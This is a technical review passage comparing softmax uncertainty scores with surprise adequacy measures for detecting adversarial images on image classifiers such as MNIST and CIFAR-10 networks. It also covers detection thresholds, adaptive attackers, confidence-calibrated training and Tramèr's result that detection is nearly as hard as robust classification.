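Ma and colleagues made the adversarial images for both the preprint and the article with Foolbox, a Python library of attacks. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) explain in *Foolbox* that the library's attacks, even FGSM, adjust their own settings to find the smallest change that fools the network. In *Gradient-based attacks*, a manual for a later version of the library, FGSM by default tries up to 1,000 step sizes in increasing order and stops at the first that changes the label. BIM by default searches for a suitable limit on the change and ends each run as soon as the label is wrong, so it resembles BIM-A rather than BIM-B.

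Ma and colleagues do not list their settings, but they describe FGSM as an attack that continues until the label changes, which fits these defaults. They also write in the article that most of their attacks are designed to keep the change to the image small, not to produce confident errors. So all five attacks were probably minimal, which is the best case for detection by maximum probability.

The CIFAR-10 results for VGG10 fit this explanation well. The correlation for maximum probability was between 0.703 and 0.706 for all five attacks, and the ceiling for 10,000 adversarial images is 0.705. If every attack left its images near a tie, we would expect almost perfect correlations that hardly vary between attacks.

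A small part of the adversarial set may be unaltered images. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, if the network already misclassifies an image, the library returns it unchanged and counts it as adversarial. VGG10 mislabelled 8% of the clean images, so about 800 of its 10,000 "adversarial" images could be copies of ordinary mistakes. Each such mistake would then count twice, which should slightly lower the result for any score that detects ordinary mistakes less well than adversarial images.

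The stopping rule cannot explain the reversal, since Ma and colleagues used Foolbox both times, but it may explain much of maximum probability's lead over surprise in the article. LSA in particular did far better on BIM-B than on BIM-A in Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. A fairer comparison would need both kinds of attack, but neither the preprint nor the article includes one designed to make the network confident in its wrong label.

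## Later comparisons of uncertainty and surprise on the same images

Ma and colleagues ranked maximum probability above both surprise scores, but their attacks probably all stopped near the decision boundary. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, by Weiss and colleagues, included attacks that usually go further past it, and DSA performed much better than every softmax score.

### Ambiguous images and adversarial images

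Weiss and colleagues compared 16 detectors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained four kinds of network five times each: a small convolutional network, a fully connected one, a DenseNet and a ResNet-50. The detectors had to distinguish adversarial images made with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool from clean images, not wrong predictions from correct ones.

They also tested the detectors on images that could belong to either of two classes. To make these, they trained autoencoders on two classes at a time, pushing the classes into separate clusters, and generated images from points between the clusters. They kept a test image only if its estimated probabilities for the two classes differed by at most 0.25. On the MNIST version, the networks gave the more probable label 53% of the time, but that label was among their top two classes 98% of the time. The training data included 20,000 similar images,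 so the ambiguous test images resembled data the networks had been trained on.

The table gives the ROC-AUC for the main scores. The Mahalanobis distance is the cheaper surprise score from Kim and colleagues' later work.

| Score | MNIST, ambiguous | MNIST, adversarial | Fashion-MNIST, ambiguous | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
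| Margin | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Gini score | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Mutual information, dropout | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| DSA | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

Softmax scores measure uncertainty among the classes a network was trained on. They rise when an image has features of two classes, whether or not it looks like the training data. Surprise scores measure how much an image differs from the training data, and the ambiguous images were similar to it. Part of the softmax scores' success comes from the training. Networks trained only on clean MNIST images gave the ambiguous ones an average entropy of 0.73, compared with 1.22 for networks trained on both kinds (both figures are apparently in bits).

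LSA even ranked the clean image as more surprising than the ambiguous one in 83% of MNIST pairs. This may be because the autoencoders' images varied less than people's handwriting, so the traces of these images lay close together in the training data and had a high density.

DSA and the Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images better than the softmax scores did. LSA did better than the softmax scores on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST. Mutual information, computed using dropout, scored almost the same as a single softmax output on both datasets.

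Weiss and colleagues note that the softmax results depend on how far an attack goes past the decision boundary, but they report only one figure for all four attacks. The ROC-AUC for a mix of attacks is the average of each attack's ROC-AUC, weighted by its share of the images, so good detection of one attack could mask poor detection of the others. If DeepFool supplied a quarter of the images and maximum probability detected them perfectly, the other three attacks would average 0.72 on MNIST and 0.48 on Fashion-MNIST, where detection would be no better than guessing.

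The appendix lists the same averages, to two decimals, for all four kinds of network. Identical averages are very unlikely, because the fully connected network labelled only 91% of clean MNIST images correctly and the other three labelled 99% correctly. The appendix probably repeats the overall averages four times, so it lacks the separate results needed to check whether the ranking holds for each kind of network.

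### Mistakes among the most suspicious inputs

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that built KuK) also found DSA ahead. They compared 15 ways to choose test inputs, using 13 models and 30 combinations of model and test set. Ten methods worked in all 30 combinations, and five only in the 22 that involved classification. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, which gives 1,640 scenarios.

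This study measures how many of the chosen inputs the model got wrong, not how well a score detects adversarial images, although the two are nearly the same on MNIST. Half of the 10,000 images in the mixed test set were adversarial, in equal parts from FGSM, BIM and PGD. The network labelled 98.68% of the original test images correctly but only 50.06% of the mixed set, so almost every attack must have succeeded.

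The table converts the results to the percentage of chosen inputs that the model misclassified, averaged over the four budgets. The film reviews and Android apps each have two classes. Zhang and colleagues used the same three attacks on the apps and two text attacks on the reviews.

| Adversarial test set | Random choice | Gini score | Entropy | LSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 49% | 95% | 94% | 50% | 100% |
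| Film reviews | 31% | 51% | 51% | 6% | 96% |
| Android apps | 9% | 32% | 32% | 24% | 99% |

On MNIST, DSA was perfect, the two softmax scores were close behind, and LSA was no better than random choice. The softmax result is compatible with the less favorable 0.79 that Weiss and colleagues found, because Zhang and colleagues looked at no more than the top 200 of 10,000 images. About 1,667 of the images came from FGSM, so 200 uncertain images among those would give a near-perfect result even if every BIM and PGD image looked certain. A detector also has to judge the images further down the ranking.

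The images selected using DSA were also less varied. Zhang and colleagues grouped the mislabelled images by their features and treated each group as a separate fault. On adversarial MNIST, the images selected using DSA covered an average of 6.75 groups, compared with 16.5 for the Gini score, 12.5 for entropy and 11.25 for random selection.

Uncertainty scores have a natural limit in two-class tasks, because the most uncertain inputs have a probability near 0.5 for each class, and a reasonably calibrated model gets only about half of these wrong. The 51% for film reviews is close to this limit.

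DSA's results on the reviews are harder to explain. Even among unaltered reviews, 93% to 99% of those it chose were misclassified, depending on the model. With only two classes, reversing the model's label on those reviews would have been right at least 93% of the time. This could happen if the traces contain information that the model's last step fails to use. It could also happen if the program compared each review with its correct class instead of the predicted one, which would reveal the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison only as "same-class versus different-class neighbors", which could refer to either the correct or the predicted class.

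Across all 22 classification settings, DSA found an average of 105 of a possible 125 mistakes, compared with 59 for each of the two softmax scores, and it was in the best statistical group in 21 settings. Other teams did not find such a lead on ordinary data. Weiss and Tonella repeated Feng and colleagues' comparison of the Gini score with surprise coverage and neuron coverage, training 32,200 models for four tasks and eight test sets. They confirmed that the Gini score was better at ranking mistakes first, and found that maximum probability and entropy did equally well. Their study is the largest of these comparisons and the least exposed to chance differences in training, because they repeated the experiments on 100 separately trained models. But its main result for surprise concerns coverage, which is a weaker way to order images than raw DSA.

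### Images designed to mislead the scores

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, examined what happens when a network's uncertainty does not indicate whether its prediction is correct. They tested eight selection methods, including maximum probability, the Gini score and DSA, but not LSA or entropy. They used two networks for each of five image collections: MNIST, house numbers, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

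They made two kinds of difficult image with a search program similar to KuK, which changed contrast and brightness and added blur and noise:

- **Uncertain but correct images** kept the right label with a top probability of at most 0.5 and a margin of at most 0.01.
- **Confident errors** had a wrong label with a probability above 0.95.

These limits applied to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. The other collections had looser limits for at least one kind of image, and on CIFAR-100 an error counted as confident above 0.5. The confident errors are adversarial images in the sense used here, although they did not come from a standard attack.

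Hu and colleagues let each method choose a number of images equal to a tenth of the original test set. They divided the number of mistakes the method found by the most it could have found, then averaged the result over the ten networks.

| Test set | Random choice | Maximum probability | Gini score | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Uncertain but correct images added | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
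| Confident errors added, all mistakes | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Confident errors added, only those errors | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

On the original images, DSA came close to the softmax scores and narrowly beat maximum probability on two of the ten networks. The softmax scores collapsed on the added images because of how Hu and colleagues made those images. Maximum probability necessarily flags an image with a top probability of 0.5 and usually cannot flag one above 0.95. The more informative result is that DSA found no more of the confident errors than random choice did.

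But the DSA figures can't be correct if the program computed DSA as defined. LeNet-5, one of the MNIST networks, mislabelled 113 of the original 10,000 images. When each measure selected 1,000 images, DSA found about 108 of these errors and maximum probability about 107. Hu and colleagues then added 1,000 confident errors. Maximum probability found none of the new errors and about 110 of the old ones, the same as before within rounding. DSA found about 90 of the new errors but only about 10 of the old ones.

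An image's DSA depends on its own trace and the training traces, so adding other test images can't change the original images' distances or their order. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added images changed the distances between the test and training data, but this can't be true for the original images. About 910 of the 1,000 images selected using DSA still came from the original set, and these should have included nearly all of the 108 mistakes. A program that matched scores to the wrong images would produce this pattern, since it would be selecting at random. The result is therefore weak evidence that DSA misses confident errors. The drop from 0.61 to 0.16 on the uncertain images may have the same cause, though DSA could also have ranked those images above the real mistakes.

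### Larger images and a transformer

Most of these experiments used small images and convolutional networks. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* adds a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and computes how they relate, and photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The paper also covers Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. Each adversarial image came from one of five attacks chosen at random (FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool), and half of each test set was adversarial.

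The measure is the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which is high when mislabelled images come early in the ranking. A random order gives about 50%. APFD can be converted to a ROC-AUC for detecting mislabelled images. If the network mislabels a share *q* of the test set and *A* is the ROC-AUC:

APFD = 0.5 + (*A* − 0.5) × (1 − *q*)

A perfect ranking therefore scores only 1 − *q*/2, or 75% when half of the images are mislabelled. The next table shows results for adversarial test sets. DuFP is the paper's own method. The ROC-AUC values are estimates that assume every attack succeeded.

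| Collection | Entropy, APFD | DuFP, APFD | Entropy, ROC-AUC | DuFP, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 52.0% | 66.8% | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.8% | 55.6% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| House numbers | 50.3% | 65.8% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 83.6% | 85.1% | – | – |

Entropy barely detected adversarial images in the three collections of small images, and maximum probability, the margin and the Gini score performed within about one percentage point of it. If some of the attacks failed, the true ROC-AUC for entropy would be even closer to 0.5. Yet two of the five attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, usually make only minimal changes to an image. If entropy did well on those two, it must have done worse than chance on the other three.

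The attacks on the ImageNet transformer must have failed often, so the high softmax scores there may not mean that these scores detect adversarial images much better on a transformer. DuFP could score 85.1% only if the network mislabelled at most 30% of the test set. The transformer had 89% accuracy, so the clean half accounts for about 6 of those 30 percentage points, leaving at most 24 for the adversarial half. Fewer than half of the attacked photographs can therefore have received a wrong label. Entropy's high score may come largely from detecting ordinary mistakes, which it also did well on clean photographs, with an APFD of 86.2%.

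All six surprise scores in the comparison had an APFD between 49% and 57% on the adversarial images, but this is weak evidence about surprise itself, because the program turned each score into surprise coverage and kept choosing images that filled a new bucket. With 1,000 buckets, the number Kim and colleagues used on MNIST, surprise could rank at most 1,000 of the 10,000 images, and the rest would have no meaningful order. The same scores also stayed close to 50% on most of the clean test sets, where other teams found that raw DSA works well. One version of DSA took 9 hours and 52 minutes on the house numbers, while entropy took 0.06 seconds.

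DuFP gives better evidence about surprise, because it also works with activation traces. It takes the trace in the last hidden layer, scales it to length 1, and finds how far away the *k*-th nearest training trace of each class is. From these distances it computes two scores:

- **Atypicality** rises with the distance for the predicted class.
- **Ambiguity** rises with the ratio of that distance to the distance for the closest rival class (with an adjustment if the classes differ in size).

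DuFP takes the logarithms of the ambiguity and atypicality scores, rescales both to between 0 and 1, and adds them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. On ImageNet, the weight on atypicality was only 0.01. Performance was usually best when both scores were used, and ambiguity contributed more.

DuFP's atypicality part resembles LSA, and its ambiguity part resembles the variant of DSA that measures both distances from the new image. DuFP uses the softmax output only to get the predicted label. Its lead over entropy on small images therefore suggests that traces contain signs of an attack that the output probabilities lack. The comparison doesn't show whether adding a softmax score to a surprise score would help, since neither part of DuFP is a softmax score.

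### The comparisons side by side

The teams rank the measures differently, and much of the difference corresponds to the attacks they used. Maximum softmax probability ranked first when the attacks probably stopped at the decision boundary, while DSA ranked first on mixes of FGSM, BIM and PGD, with or without DeepFool. This fits the explanation that softmax scores miss confident errors that surprise scores detect, though the studies also differ in their targets and measures. The most direct test would be to compare both kinds of score on each attack separately, but none of the four later studies that used altered images reports those results.

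| Study | Target | Attacks or altered images | Measure | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2019 preprint | Wrong predictions | FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool | Kendall correlation | Uncertainty scores far above LSA and DSA |
| Ma and colleagues, 2021 article | Wrong predictions | The same, BIM, Carlini-Wagner | Kendall correlation | Maximum probability, then DSA, then LSA |
| Weiss and Tonella, 2022 | Wrong predictions | Clean and corrupted data | How early mistakes appear | Softmax scores about equal, all above surprise coverage |
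| Weiss and colleagues, 2022 | Adversarial images | FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool | ROC-AUC | Mahalanobis distance and DSA first; LSA level with softmax on MNIST and above it on Fashion-MNIST |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | Wrong predictions | Search with blur, noise, contrast and brightness | Share of mistakes found | Softmax above DSA on original images; DSA result on confident errors doubtful |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Wrong predictions | FGSM, BIM, PGD (text attacks for film reviews) | Mistakes among 50 to 200 choices | DSA, then Gini score and entropy, then LSA |
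| *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, 2026 | Wrong predictions | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | APFD | DuFP first; softmax and surprise coverage near chance on small images |

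## From a score to a working detector, and attackers who know about it

A ROC-AUC averages a score's performance over every possible threshold, but a working detector has to use a single threshold, which determines how many attacks get through and how many clean images set off an alarm. A score with a good ROC-AUC can still do badly at every threshold its users would tolerate.

### Setting the threshold

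The simplest way to set a detection threshold needs no adversarial images. A developer computes the score for clean images held out of training, chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, and sets the threshold so that this share of the clean images would trigger an alarm. With 1,000 held-out images and a rate of 1%, the threshold lies just below the tenth-highest score. Because so few images determine the threshold, the true false-alarm rate on new images of the same kind could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Images from a different camera could change the rate much more, even without an attack.

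The other method is to train a small classifier on the scores of clean images and known adversarial images. It can combine several scores, and the developer doesn't have to decide in advance whether a high or a low value is suspicious. But it learns only from the attacks in its training data. Feinman and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier detector, a small network trained on adversarial images, because nobody knew how much of the range of possible attacks those images covered, and a new attack might get past it. The dropout-variance detector trained on a fast gradient attack, for example, ranked BIM-B images almost exactly backwards.

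### Rare attacks and false alarms

Many experiments use equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but in practice attacks may be rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 63 is true. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

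The next table shows what lower false-alarm rates would do if the detector still caught 80 of the 100 adversarial images.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

In practice, a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. The ROC-AUC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are.

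### Alarms on ordinary hard images

Many false alarms from an uncertainty score come from images that are hard to classify, such as a blurred photograph or a badly written digit. These alarms are errors if the system responds by blocking the sender as an attacker, but many are useful if a person reviews the image instead, because the network is more likely to be wrong about such images.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a CIFAR-10 network with about 95% accuracy whose error rate was about 0.5% on the 80% of images with the highest maximum probability. On 10,000 images, that would leave about 40 mistakes among the 8,000 accepted images and 460 among the 2,000 set aside. A person checking those 2,000 would correct roughly one label in four and catch 92% of the network's mistakes.

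Setting images aside can cause problems, though. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects its view of a speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to choose a response, and a person may have to step in.

### An early combined detector

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues built a detector from two measures, dropout variance and the negative logarithm of the kernel density in the last hidden layer. They put both on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression to weight them. To make the regression's training data, they attacked every training image that the network labelled correctly. The negatives in their tests were clean images and copies of them with random noise added. The table gives the combined detector's ROC-AUC.

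| Collection | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| House numbers | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Feinman and colleagues plotted curves showing a gain from combining the two scores over using either alone, but they gave no ROC-AUC values for the separate scores, so readers have to judge the size of the gain by eye. Some gain makes sense when the test mixes attacks, because BIM-B images from CIFAR-10 nearly always had lower uncertainty but higher surprise than their originals.

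Feinman and colleagues describe their method as independent of the attack. That is true of the two scores, but they fitted the weights in the combined detector on the same kinds of attack they used to test it. A logistic regression with two inputs has only three parameters, so it can't fit an attack in much detail. It could still give a score too much weight, or even the wrong sign, for an attack that wasn't in its training data.

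These results are far from a usable alarm. As a rough conversion, if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with the overall ROC-AUC for MNIST would catch about 39% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with the ROC-AUC for CIFAR-10 would catch about 20%. In the example with 100,000 images, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise 20 true alarms and 999 false ones.

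### Attackers who ignore the detector and attackers who know it

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector and only tries to fool the classifier. The second knows the detector's type and training method, but has no access to the trained detector or its exact training data. The third knows everything, including the detector's parameters.

Most of the experiments on softmax scores, LSA and DSA involved only the first kind of attacker. Even against that attacker, results can depend on the version of the attack. Carlini and Wagner found that dropout variance caught 75% of their own attack's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their clean originals. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10. Their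 version of the attack alters few pixels and made an average L2 change of 2.70, while Carlini and Wagner's needed only about 0.2. The networks also differed, but the smaller change may well leave the activations looking more ordinary.

Attackers who know about the detector are a much harder test:

- Carlini and Wagner found that none of ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew how it worked, although dropout variance held up best.
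- Galil and El-Yaniv found that small changes to images can make a network's uncertainty scores misleading while its accuracy stays the same.
- Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, report that standard attacks are easy to detect but that carefully designed ones can avoid detection.
- Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, found that small changes can undermine a Bayesian model's uncertainty, and that raising it is easier than lowering it.

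Better Bayesian approximations don't seem to solve the problem. Feng and colleagues found that even networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples many settings of the weights, were highly vulnerable to fairly simple attacks.

Maximum probability is especially vulnerable because a high-confidence attack can defeat it even when the attacker doesn't know it is being checked. Surprise scores also miss some attacks. For either kind of score, good performance against an attacker who is unaware of the detector is therefore little evidence of how it will perform against one who knows about it.

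### Training a network to lose confidence

Defenders can respond by changing the network so that low confidence is a better sign of an adversarial image. Ordinary adversarial training makes a network confident in the correct label only for image changes up to the size used in training. With larger changes, the network can again be confidently wrong.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, taught networks to become less confident as the change grows. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. The other half consists of altered images, and for these the network learns to output a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all *C* classes:

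target probability of the correct class = λ + (1 − λ)/*C*

λ = (1 − *d*/ε)¹⁰

Here *d* is the largest change to any pixel and ε is the limit used in training. With ten classes, the target is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 for a change one tenth of the limit, and 0.10 at the limit, where all classes are equally probable. Stutz and colleagues hoped the network's maximum probability would stay low beyond the limit and under other kinds of attack, so that a threshold on it would reject those images too.

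Their tests were stricter than most. They set the threshold using only clean images, so that it rejected at most 1% of those the network labelled correctly. They ran seven kinds of attack with up to 50 random starts and kept the most damaging result for each image. Most of the attacks tried to make the network confident in a wrong label. The table shows the error rate among images that could get past the threshold. The L∞ attacks stayed within the 0.03 limit used in training, which had included no L2 attacks.

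| Network and score | House numbers, L∞ | House numbers, L2 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum probability | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, maximum probability | 56.0% | 99.4% | 62.7% | 98.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated, maximum probability | 39.1% | 29.0% | 68.4% | 52.2% |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis distance | 73.0% | 78.1% | 94.1% | 90.6% |
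| Ordinary, LID | 91.0% | 92.2% | 99.0% | 70.6% |

A threshold on maximum probability gave an ordinary network practically no protection. The two surprise scores did somewhat better but still missed most of the errors, even though Stutz and colleagues designed their attacks to fool the classifier, not the scores. Boughdiri and colleagues note that Mahalanobis distance and LID often do worse on deeper networks and more complex images.

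Confidence-calibrated training helped most against L2 attacks, and it reduced accuracy less than adversarial training did. Its error rate without a threshold on clean CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% after adversarial training and 8.3% for the ordinary network. But its CIFAR-10 error rate under attack still rose to 92.4% with an L∞ limit of 0.06.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) adds a theoretical objection to this method. The training adjusts the probability of the correct class, but the detector uses the largest probability. On a misclassified image, these belong to different classes, so the largest probability may not behave as intended.

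### Later tests with stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues retested the method with stronger attacks. They allowed each detector to reject 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other collections. They counted an image toward the failure rate if the clean version was mislabeled or rejected, or if an attacked version was mislabeled and the detector didn't reject it. The next table compares the two sets of results for house numbers.

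| House numbers, L∞ limit | Adversarial training, Stutz | Adversarial training, Chen | Confidence-calibrated, Stutz | Confidence-calibrated, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.03 | 56.0% | 53.9% | 39.1% | 54.7% |
| About 0.06 | 88.4% | 88.2% | 53.1% | 94.5% |

The measures differ a little, but the figures for adversarial training hardly changed, while confidence-calibrated training lost its advantage. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse results for confidence-calibrated training to their stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, it failed on 72.3% of images at the lower limit and 91.2% at the higher one. It kept a real advantage only on MNIST, where at an L∞ limit of 0.4 it failed on 24.5% of images and adversarial training failed on all of them.

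Even on MNIST, Chen and colleagues found that for 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel was enough to make the detector reject the image. This is largely because, with a training limit of 0.3, a change of 0.02 already lowers the training target for the correct class to about 0.55. An attacker who can't get a wrong label accepted could still make the system unusable by causing it to reject nearly every image.

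Chen and colleagues therefore counted the rejection of slightly altered images as a failure too. They proposed a detector that searches the area close to each image and rejects the image if the label changes there. This tests directly for closeness to a decision boundary, which uncertainty scores measure only indirectly. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a threshold on maximum probability had a failure rate of 50.0% at the smaller limit and 89.5% at the larger one. The new detector lowered these rates to 43.3% and 82.9%. Most attacks at the larger limit still succeeded, and the search adds ten gradient steps for every image.

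### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstood every attack would also solve much of the problem of labelling adversarial images correctly, which detection was meant to avoid.

Suppose a detector accepts a clean image with the correct label. Suppose also that, for every altered version within a distance ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

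1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within a distance of ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that label.

This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the clean original is one and lies within ε/2 of the altered image. Any image it finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of the original, where every image the detector accepts gets the correct label.

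A detector that is reliable on 90% of CIFAR-10 images for changes up to 8/255 therefore implies a classifier that is reliable on 90% for changes up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79%. Conversely, Tramèr also proved that a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 yields a detector that withstands changes up to ε, though it may reject more clean images.

The word "nearly" in the title refers to the halved distance and to a larger gap in computation. The search in the second step is normally far too slow to run for a neural network, so nobody can use the theorem to build a practical classifier. A good detector would therefore be surprising only if unlimited computing time doesn't by itself make classifiers robust. Tramèr leaves that question open but gives two reasons to think it doesn't. Researchers had proved that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier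 needs more data, however much computation it uses. Adversarial training can also already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 *training* images, which suggests that the shortage is in data rather than computation.

The proof also requires a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The L2 and L∞ distances qualify, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not.

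Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For most of them, the lower bound on reliability was 100% minus three rates: clean images mislabelled, clean images wrongly flagged, and adversarial images missed. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies a classifier that is at least 56% reliable at half the distance. The best existing classifier reached 10% at that distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table gives the results for three scores discussed earlier.

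| Detector | Collection and largest change | Reliability implied by its results | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout variance | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Many of these detectors had been tested against only a fixed set of attacks, and their developers did not claim a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr treated their results as if they held for every attack within the same distance. The implausible numbers this produced show that the original measurements can't be used as worst-case estimates, though the measurements themselves may be correct.

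Certified methods come with a mathematical guarantee against every change within a limit. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector was reliable on 37% of images at a distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier on 39% at 4/255. With both distances doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%. For these certified methods, detection was about as hard as the theorem suggests.

### What a security claim requires

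When a team uses a score to choose which images to label, it faces no attacker and can judge the score on its own data. A claim that a detector stops attacks needs much more evidence.

The evaluation has to include both standard attacks and attacks by someone who knows about the detector. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) now explicitly requires this, and *GraphRectify* (2026) includes such attacks in its final tests. The researchers should state what the attacker knows and how much they may change each image.

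An informed attack can still be too weak to show that a detector is robust. Tramèr describes an MNIST detector that seemed to withstand informed attacks with an L2 change of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often have replaced a 7 with a real 2. No detector could reliably catch that, so the attack in the test must have missed this simple option.

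Running several attacks, each from many random starts, makes such a failure less likely, as long as the researchers keep the worst result for each image. When Stutz and colleagues attacked the confidence-calibrated network on house numbers, the strongest single run produced an error rate of 23.6%. Taking the worst result for each image across all 84 runs raised the rate to 39.1%.

Results should include the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest 1% and warn against reporting accuracy alone. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, an accuracy of 60% could come from a useful detector that catches a fifth of the attacks with no false alarms, or from one that catches every attack but flags 80% of the clean images. ROC-AUC alone isn't enough either, and Tramèr could not derive a useful bound from it. If researchers also report how often the whole system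 fails, counting mislabelled and rejected clean images, readers can compare the detector with the best classifier at half the distance.

MNIST alone is not a sufficient test. Carlini and Wagner found that kernel density was among the most effective detectors on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10. They also ask researchers to publish their code, because the developers of seven of the ten detectors they studied had not released theirs, even on request.
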